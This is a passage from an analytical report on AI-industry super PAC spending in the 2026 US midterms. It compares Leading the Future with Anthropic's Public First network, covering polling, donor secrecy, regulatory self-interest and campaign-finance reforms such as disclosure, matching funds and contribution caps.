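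### How much AI weighs in the vote

AI was a minor issue for most voters at the start of 2026. *What the public really thinks about AI* cites a December 2025 AP-NORC poll that asked people to name five problems for the government to work on in 2026. Only 3% mentioned anything to do with technology, AI or social media. In a survey by the Democratic polling project Navigator, 7% put AI among their top five issues. The Blue Rose Research ranking that put AI 29th dates from January.

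In the November exit poll, more than half of midterm voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. AI did become more important to voters during the year, but the rise from 3% in the AP-NORC poll to over 50% exaggerates the change because the questions were different. AP-NORC respondents had to come up with issues themselves, whereas exit poll respondents were asked about AI by name, which makes it much easier to agree that it mattered. The exit poll question also covered data centres.

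Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress told Fortune (2026) after the New York primary that he was "not convinced that AI is a top priority for voters". At the end of October, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, still ranked the economy as the top issue, though they saw AI becoming part of how people talk about the economy. They report that 21 potential Democratic presidential candidates had nearly quadrupled their mentions of technology on X since January. These politicians may be responding to voters' concerns or anticipating them.

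Voters hadn't settled on which party they trusted with AI. In a New York Times/Siena poll in September, Republicans led Democrats on the issue by 42% to 40%, within the margin of error. They trailed by 32 points among voters under 30 but led by 15 among those aged 45 to 64. Rothschild (2026) points out in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* that Republicans led on no other issue in the poll. Days later, a YouGov poll cited by Mills and Curi found that likely voters trusted Democrats more on AI. Because opinion is so unsettled, candidates in both parties can still support AI safeguards without seeming to join the other side. This matters to donors who need Republican votes in the Senate.

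Attacks on a candidate's AI money can work even on voters who don't care about AI policy. Blue Rose Research (2026) found that 64% of people, and 67% of swing voters, thought things in America were rigged for the elite. People who believe this may resent a rich industry's support for a candidate whatever the industry wants. Saying that a candidate's backers want stricter AI rules helps her mainly with voters who care about AI rules, and most voters still rank that issue below the cost of living. This puts the pro-regulation side at a disadvantage in arguments about its money.

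### Welcoming the help or disowning it

The 2026 races offer only weak evidence on whether candidates do better to welcome a super PAC's help or disown it.

Bores accepted the pro-regulation committees' help and made the industry's attacks part of his campaign. After losing, he told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). If so, it helped his cause more than his campaign, since his rivals kept using his backers against him. Micah Lasher, who beat him, rejected both sides in his victory speech. Lasher had already won and had no AI committee's support to lose, so his success doesn't show that disowning such help wins votes.

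Jared Moskowitz won his Florida seat with Leading the Future's support, against a Republican whom Public First backed. His win suggests that a candidate can win despite having the industry's help in a good year for their party. In Utah, Representative Blake Moore won his Republican primary despite an attack over a related issue. According to Axios, his opponent, Karianne Lisonbee, tried to make his position on a large proposed data centre central to the race. Moore didn't oppose the project. He talked about national security and said that local communities should have a say over water.

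Candidates are easier to criticise when their backers oppose the position they claim to hold. The Common Dreams campaigner singled out a candidate who claimed to favour some regulation while getting "massive support from an industry that wants none". That phrase overstates Leading the Future's opposition to regulation, but the charge is simple enough to fit in an advertisement.

The 2028 primaries will probably test more directly how voters respond when candidates disown AI money. If 83% of likely Democratic primary voters want their nominee to refuse AI companies' money, several candidates will presumably promise to do so. That promise would cover Anthropic's money as well as OpenAI's. If a candidate made it and then welcomed advertisements from the Public First network, her rivals could attack her just by mentioning the $40 million. She would have to explain that Anthropic's gifts were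 for public education, that the group's other donors were secret, and that its aims were good.

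## The objection that counter-PACs distort elections too

People who want candidates to refuse AI money usually mean all of it. They think voters should decide how to govern AI, and that having a few rich people fund both sides doesn't make the decision more democratic. The Public First network may want better laws than Leading the Future does, but it also picks which candidates voters hear about, floods local elections with outside advertising and hides most of its donors. Its best-known backer is a company with a stake in the rules.

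Campaign Legal Center argues in its September study that when an industry's biggest players dominate the debate about how to regulate it, they drown out everyone else. It treats OpenAI, Anthropic, their leaders and their investors as one industry that is following the example of oil and drug companies. A second network with different views on AI is little help if both depend on people who profit from the technology.

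Public Citizen is more selective. In *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs*, Claypool (2026) uses "corporate supremacist" for committees that put their business backers' interests above any party or candidate. He lists Fairshake, Leading the Future and a sports betting committee, but not Public First's committees. Their absence doesn't mean he cleared them, because he counted corporate gifts that super PACs report to the FEC, and Anthropic gave to a nonprofit. He also attributes $50 million of Leading the Future's money to the firm Andreessen Horowitz, while other trackers list it under the firm's two founders.

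AI money is a small part of election spending. Public Citizen (2026) put corporate spending on the midterms at $650 million after the second quarter. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that political advertising had passed $11 billion by the week before the election. The two AI networks spent about $64 million. That is too little to distort a national election but more than enough to distort a primary.

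### Who gets to be a serious candidate

An individual could give a House candidate at most $3,500 for a 2026 primary, but Greg and Anna Brockman could give Leading the Future $12.5 million each. Donors who give that much can make an unknown candidate familiar or make a legislator reconsider running. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) quotes Michael Beckel of Issue One, a group that wants less money in politics, as saying that such spending "really helps shape who is at the table" when Congress writes laws.

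Counter-PAC donors have the same power. Robert Peters and Alex Bores were both state legislators who had worked on AI regulation, but Public First's super PACs spent nothing on Peters in Illinois and about $13.2 million on Bores in New York. Voters in neither district had any say in that decision.

The usual reply is that if one side refuses to spend, the other side's money still influences the election. In Manhattan, a refusal would have given Leading the Future's four main donors more influence over the primary. This is a good defence of answering an attack, but it covers only part of Public First's spending. The two networks were on opposite sides in just two races, where Leading the Future's committees spent about $8.5 million. Matching that would have taken about a third of the $26.4 million that Public First's super PACs spent.

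The network's supporters can answer that every vote in Congress counts equally, so electing someone else in one state can offset an industry ally in another. On that argument, the fair comparison is between national totals. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counts $44.4 million from committees that favour AI safety or oppose the industry on populist grounds, and $27.9 million from the industry's side. The industry committees' own totals come to about $37.6 million, but the pro-regulation side spent more on either figure. Supporters could still point to state races, where Meta's committees had $65 million ready and Public First's super PACs spent nothing.

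### Does majority support justify the money?

According to Transformer, Brad Carson has said that the public agrees with Public First, so it needs less money than Leading the Future. Most people do want AI regulation. A committee that helps a majority get what it wants seems less of a threat to democracy than one that helps an industry resist that majority.

Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that both networks' advertisements often left out AI, which weakens this argument. Think Big praised a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", while its sister committee called Chris Gober of Texas a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees likewise ran advertisements that were friendly or hostile to Trump depending on the audience. Someone who votes for Colin Allred because an advertisement says he will stand up to Trump has not endorsed AI safeguards, though she might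 support them if asked.

Majority opinion also only partly matches the network's aims. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed data centres in their area, but the network's donors did not fund it to stop data centres. Leading the Future could also claim majority support for some of its aims, such as protecting children online.

Independent spending is lawful speech, and this defense applies equally to Leading the Future and Public First. It is a good reason for the government not to ban their advertisements, but it doesn't show that the spending is good for elections.

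### When opposing sums add up

Equal spending on two candidates changes an election even if it leaves their chances roughly the same. The AI committees spent $27.4 million in New York's 12th district, about $250 for every vote cast. That was far more than the $16.8 million that Bores, Micah Lasher, Jack Schlossberg and George Conway had raised between them by 3 June. Candidates without a rich backer and issues such as housing had to compete for attention with advertisements for and against Bores.

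Citizens Union's *How Big Money Lost and Small Donors Won* (2025) describes a smaller version of this in a 2025 New York City Council primary in East Harlem and the South Bronx. A super PAC funded by one investor planned to spend $1.6 million on one candidate. It spent only $383,000, but nine other groups also spent money on the race. Outside spending reached $1.66 million in a race with fewer than 16,000 votes, and the investor's candidate lost. Most of the escalation was a response to a plan that the first group never fully carried out. Leading the Future's reported pledge to spend $10 million against Bores may have had a similar effect.

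Voters can still learn more from two sides' advertising than from one side's. If only Think Big had advertised about Bores, voters would have heard a lot about his old job at Palantir and less about why an AI committee disliked him. That justifies a reply, but not necessarily $19.3 million. Bores was already level with Lasher before most of the money arrived, and the late advertising seems to have changed little.

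### Hidden donors and hidden payees

Each network hides a different part of its finances.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Donors to the super PACs | Named, and mostly four people | Mostly the network's own nonprofit, whose donors are secret |
| Donors to the nonprofit | Not published | Not published, though Anthropic announced its own gifts |
| Firms that the super PACs paid | Two companies received over 90% of two committees' spending | Filings name outside firms, at least in some cases |

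Leading the Future's payments drew a formal complaint. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) explains that Think Big and American Mission reported paying nearly all their money to corporations set up shortly after the committees. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) adds that the two corporations were registered in Delaware on the same day and give mail centres as their addresses. Between January and early May 2026, they received more than $10 million. Campaign Legal Center alleges that the corporations are shells that hide which firms made the advertisements and contacted voters. If so, outsiders can't check whether the committees used the same consultants as the candidates or paid inflated fees to friends.

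Leading the Future has other gaps in disclosure. Its nonprofit, Build American AI, almost certainly has unnamed donors, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) cites a WIRED investigation that found that the nonprofit was behind undisclosed advertising by left-of-centre influencers on TikTok and Instagram. Transformer also reports that Perplexity, an AI company barred from election spending because it is a government contractor, gave Leading the Future $100,000 through a technically separate entity.

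Public First's secrecy is worse for voters because it hides the people who want something from the election. Experiments on disclosure suggest that voters discount an advertisement when they learn about its donors, and they would learn much less from a list of consultants. In the spring, Transformer calculated that unnamed donors had sent at least $5.5 million to the network's super PACs through Public First Action. By the end of September the figure was at least $24.3 million. The nonprofit told Axios in June that it had raised $20 million in ten days. Anthropic supplied none of it, and the donors have still not been publicly identified.

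Public First Action won't disclose who is paying for its efforts to elect the lawmakers who would write AI rules. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000 under his own name, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". It is common in Washington, but it conflicts with the group's own platform, which lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue and asks AI companies to show the public how they manage risks.

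Anthropic was not open about its gift either. It did not correct mistaken reports that the money would back candidates, which let Public First look like a well-funded opponent of the industry and gave Anthropic some of the benefits of a large campaign gift. Transformer thinks this probably attracted other donors and gave politicians cover to support regulation.

### Do the replies justify secrecy?

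The arguments for spending don't justify hiding the donors. A counter-PAC can answer an industry's advertisements just as quickly with money from named donors. Secrecy may make each advertisement more persuasive, but only by hiding information that voters would have taken into account. Public First also can't say that it must hide its donors to keep up with its opponent, since Leading the Future's super PACs name theirs.

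If most of the public agrees with the network, its donors should also have less to fear from being named. Free speech is also a weak defence of secrecy. In *Citizens United*, the decision that allowed unlimited independent spending by corporations, the Supreme Court upheld disclosure rules by eight votes to one. It reasoned that people can judge speech better when they know who paid for it.

Some donors may have a good reason to stay anonymous. An employee of a company that opposes regulation could lose her job, and Trump has publicly attacked Anthropic, so a business that relies on federal contracts might fear retaliation. Such risks could justify protecting particular donors who show they are in danger, but they are a poor reason to hide every donor, including any who gave millions. Public First Action cited a general policy when it declined to discuss its donors with Transformer, and did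 not mention these risks.

Secrecy also makes it impossible to check Anthropic's own defence. Federal contractors may not give to committees that support federal candidates, and Anthropic won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Before Anthropic had given anything, the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* described the risk that a contractor could get around this ban by giving to a nonprofit that then gives to a super PAC. Craig Holman, a Public Citizen lobbyist, told the paper that earmarking money for the super PAC would break the law but that the FEC tends to "look the other way". Penalties can also be small, as when the FEC fined one contractor $56,000 over an illegal $300,000 gift to a super PAC.

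Anthropic says it barred Public First Action from using its money in elections, which would keep the company within the law. But outsiders cannot confirm that the nonprofit kept the money separate. Anthropic would be the first to benefit if the nonprofit published its accounts.

### What Anthropic could gain from regulation

*Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) quotes the former diplomat James Andrew Lewis, who told the New York Post, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." Economists call this raising rivals' costs. A safety rule that costs every developer $20 million a year would be a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue but could ruin a startup.

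The recent state laws mostly avoid that problem. New York's RAISE Act covers only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so it doesn't apply to small startups. Anthropic could still gain an advantage over other large companies if it already does what the law requires and they don't. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, adds that supporting safety laws is good publicity because it makes the company look trustworthy to a suspicious public.

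Anthropic's July statement lists the rules it supports. Their likely effects on its business are mixed.

| Rule | Possible gain for Anthropic | Possible cost to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, with published results | Rivals that publish less must catch up | More evidence for regulators to use against it |
| Independent evaluation | Outside confirmation of its safety claims | Slower releases |
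| Civil penalties | Less careful rivals pay more | Fines for its own failures |
| Government power to slow or block dangerous models | A rival's release could be stopped | Its own most valuable models could be stopped |
| Tighter controls on chips and on copying models | Weaker Chinese competitors | Little, since chip makers would lose most of the sales |

Suspicion of self-interest is strongest for the last row. Besides export controls, Anthropic wants to curb "distillation attacks", in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. Curbing them would protect Anthropic's products from imitation, so this is the rule the company would be most likely to support even if it cared only about money. There may be good security reasons for it too.

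The power to block models is the best evidence on the other side. Anthropic makes some of the most powerful models, so it would be subject to that power sooner than most companies. The power also conflicts with the company's earlier objection to SB 1047, since blocking a release means acting before any harm has occurred.

Lansing is less impressed, because Anthropic opposed SB 1047 and then endorsed the much weaker SB 53. He reads this as a sign that the company wants to keep control of its own regulation. He also cites a Politico report that Anthropic quietly offered legislators its own bill, which would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. A company that helps draft a bill can set the threshold so high that the power to block models is nearly useless. This is a better criticism than the claim that Anthropic wants to crush competitors,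 because legislators can check it against a bill's text.

Anthropic answered in its February announcement that AI companies should help the technology serve the public good, "not just their own interests". It was more specific in the filing for its stock market listing. Lansing quotes a passage warning investors that the measures Anthropic advocates "would apply to us and could increase our compliance burdens", delay new models and slow its growth. A company can face legal penalties for misleading investors, so the warning is stronger evidence than a press release. But such filings list nearly every imaginable risk, and Anthropic commits itself to very little by writing "could".

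Leading the Future's donors have at least as much at stake. The Brockmans' wealth depends partly on OpenAI, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in many AI companies that light regulation would help. The tech critic Molly White told NPR that the fight between the networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". These interests are a reason to distrust how both sides describe their motives, but they don't show which side's laws are better. A rule on biological weapons, for example, might be worth having even if it made Anthropic richer.

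Calling the whole Public First network a front for Anthropic also goes too far. Citation Needed's *Public First* describes Anthropic as the network's chief funder, but if Public First Action had raised $80 million by June, Anthropic's $20 million was only a quarter of it. The network could end this argument by naming its other donors.

### Disclosure and smaller donors

Public First could fix its largest problem without a new law by raising its election money through Public First PAC, which names its donors, and keeping the nonprofit for education. It would probably lose some donors, and opponents would attack the ones who stayed. Leading the Future could name its nonprofit's donors and the firms that made its advertisements.

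Congress could require much of this. Claypool supports the DISCLOSE Act, which would make groups that spend on elections reveal their large donors, including those who give through other organisations. The act would change more for Public First than for Leading the Future's super PACs. Campaign Legal Center also wants stronger rules to keep super PACs independent of candidates. Those rules would matter to both sides. Transformer reports that a watchdog had raised concerns about possible illegal coordination between Bores's campaign and Dream NYC, one of the committees that supported him.

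Disclosure would not reduce the donors' wealth. Guardrails Alliance partly addresses that problem by drawing on a broader base of donors. But raising the $8.15 million that Think Big spent against Bores would take 163,000 people giving $50 each. Guardrails has relied partly on unions, which can make large donations but at least answer to their members.

Gage reports that all five candidates the committee targeted in November lost, as did all six targeted by another populist group, Tomorrow Together. This record is less remarkable than it sounds because most industry-backed candidates in competitive races were Republicans, in a bad year for Republicans. The results do at least show that a group can oppose industry-backed candidates without a $20 million gift from an AI company.

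### Public matching funds

New York City instead gives candidates public money so that they depend less on rich donors. It matches each dollar of a resident's small donation with up to eight dollars. Super PACs spent $46 million on the city's June 2025 primary, and by Citizens Union's count, they failed in eight of the 12 competitive contests where they clearly favoured one side.

The largest failure was in the Democratic primary for mayor, where super PACs spent $26.7 million to help Andrew Cuomo, who lost to Zohran Mamdani by nearly 13 points in the final round. Mamdani's donors gave $88 on average, and public funds made up 76% of his campaign account. City law also requires advertisements to name their top donors, which let Mamdani point to those donors in a debate.

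Matching funds clearly helped Mamdani survive the outside spending, though Cuomo also had well-known weaknesses, having resigned as governor after allegations of sexual harassment. But matching funds didn't stop the spending, which was nearly 20% higher than in 2021. Super PACs spent more than $6 million helping incumbents who were in little danger. Michael Bloomberg, the largest outside donor in 2025, backed Cuomo. A year later he paid for most of the outside advertising for Lasher, who won.

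Congressional candidates have no programme like New York's. A federal version would have helped Schlossberg, Lasher and Bores raise money from ordinary people, and a legislator who could count on it might be less afraid of an industry committee. But New York's programme limits how much participating candidates may spend, while super PACs can spend without limit. In one council race, super PACs spent more attacking an incumbent than he was allowed to spend on his whole campaign. He won anyway, but a candidate facing $8 million of attacks might want to keep the option of a super PAC's help.

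### Limits on gifts to super PACs

In November 2024, Maine voters approved a $5,000 annual cap on what a donor may give to a committee for independent spending in state elections. Opponents were soon preparing to sue, according to a headline on Fortune's *super pacs* page. In July 2025, a federal magistrate judge blocked the law as a violation of free speech, and its defenders appealed.

The Supreme Court held in *Citizens United* that independent spending does not corrupt candidates. It did not rule on gifts to the groups that do the spending, which are the subject of this dispute. A federal appeals court did so two months later in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, reasoning that if the spending can't corrupt, giving money for it can't either. Maine's defenders answer that a donor can bribe a politician by promising $1 million to a super PAC that supports him, even if the super PAC knows nothing about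 the deal.

If the Supreme Court accepted that argument, the effect would reach well beyond Maine. Federal law already limits gifts to political committees to $5,000 a year, but courts have stopped the FEC from applying that limit to super PACs. If it had applied in 2026, the four people who gave Leading the Future $75 million could have given it at most $20,000 a year between them, and Dario Amodei could not have given Public First PAC $1 million.

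Under a contribution cap, rich donors could still buy advertisements themselves, though they would have to do it in their own names. They could also give without limit to nonprofits, which may spend up to about half their money on campaigns. Unless Congress also required nonprofits to name their donors, the cap would push Leading the Future to raise money from undisclosed donors through a nonprofit, as Public First already does.
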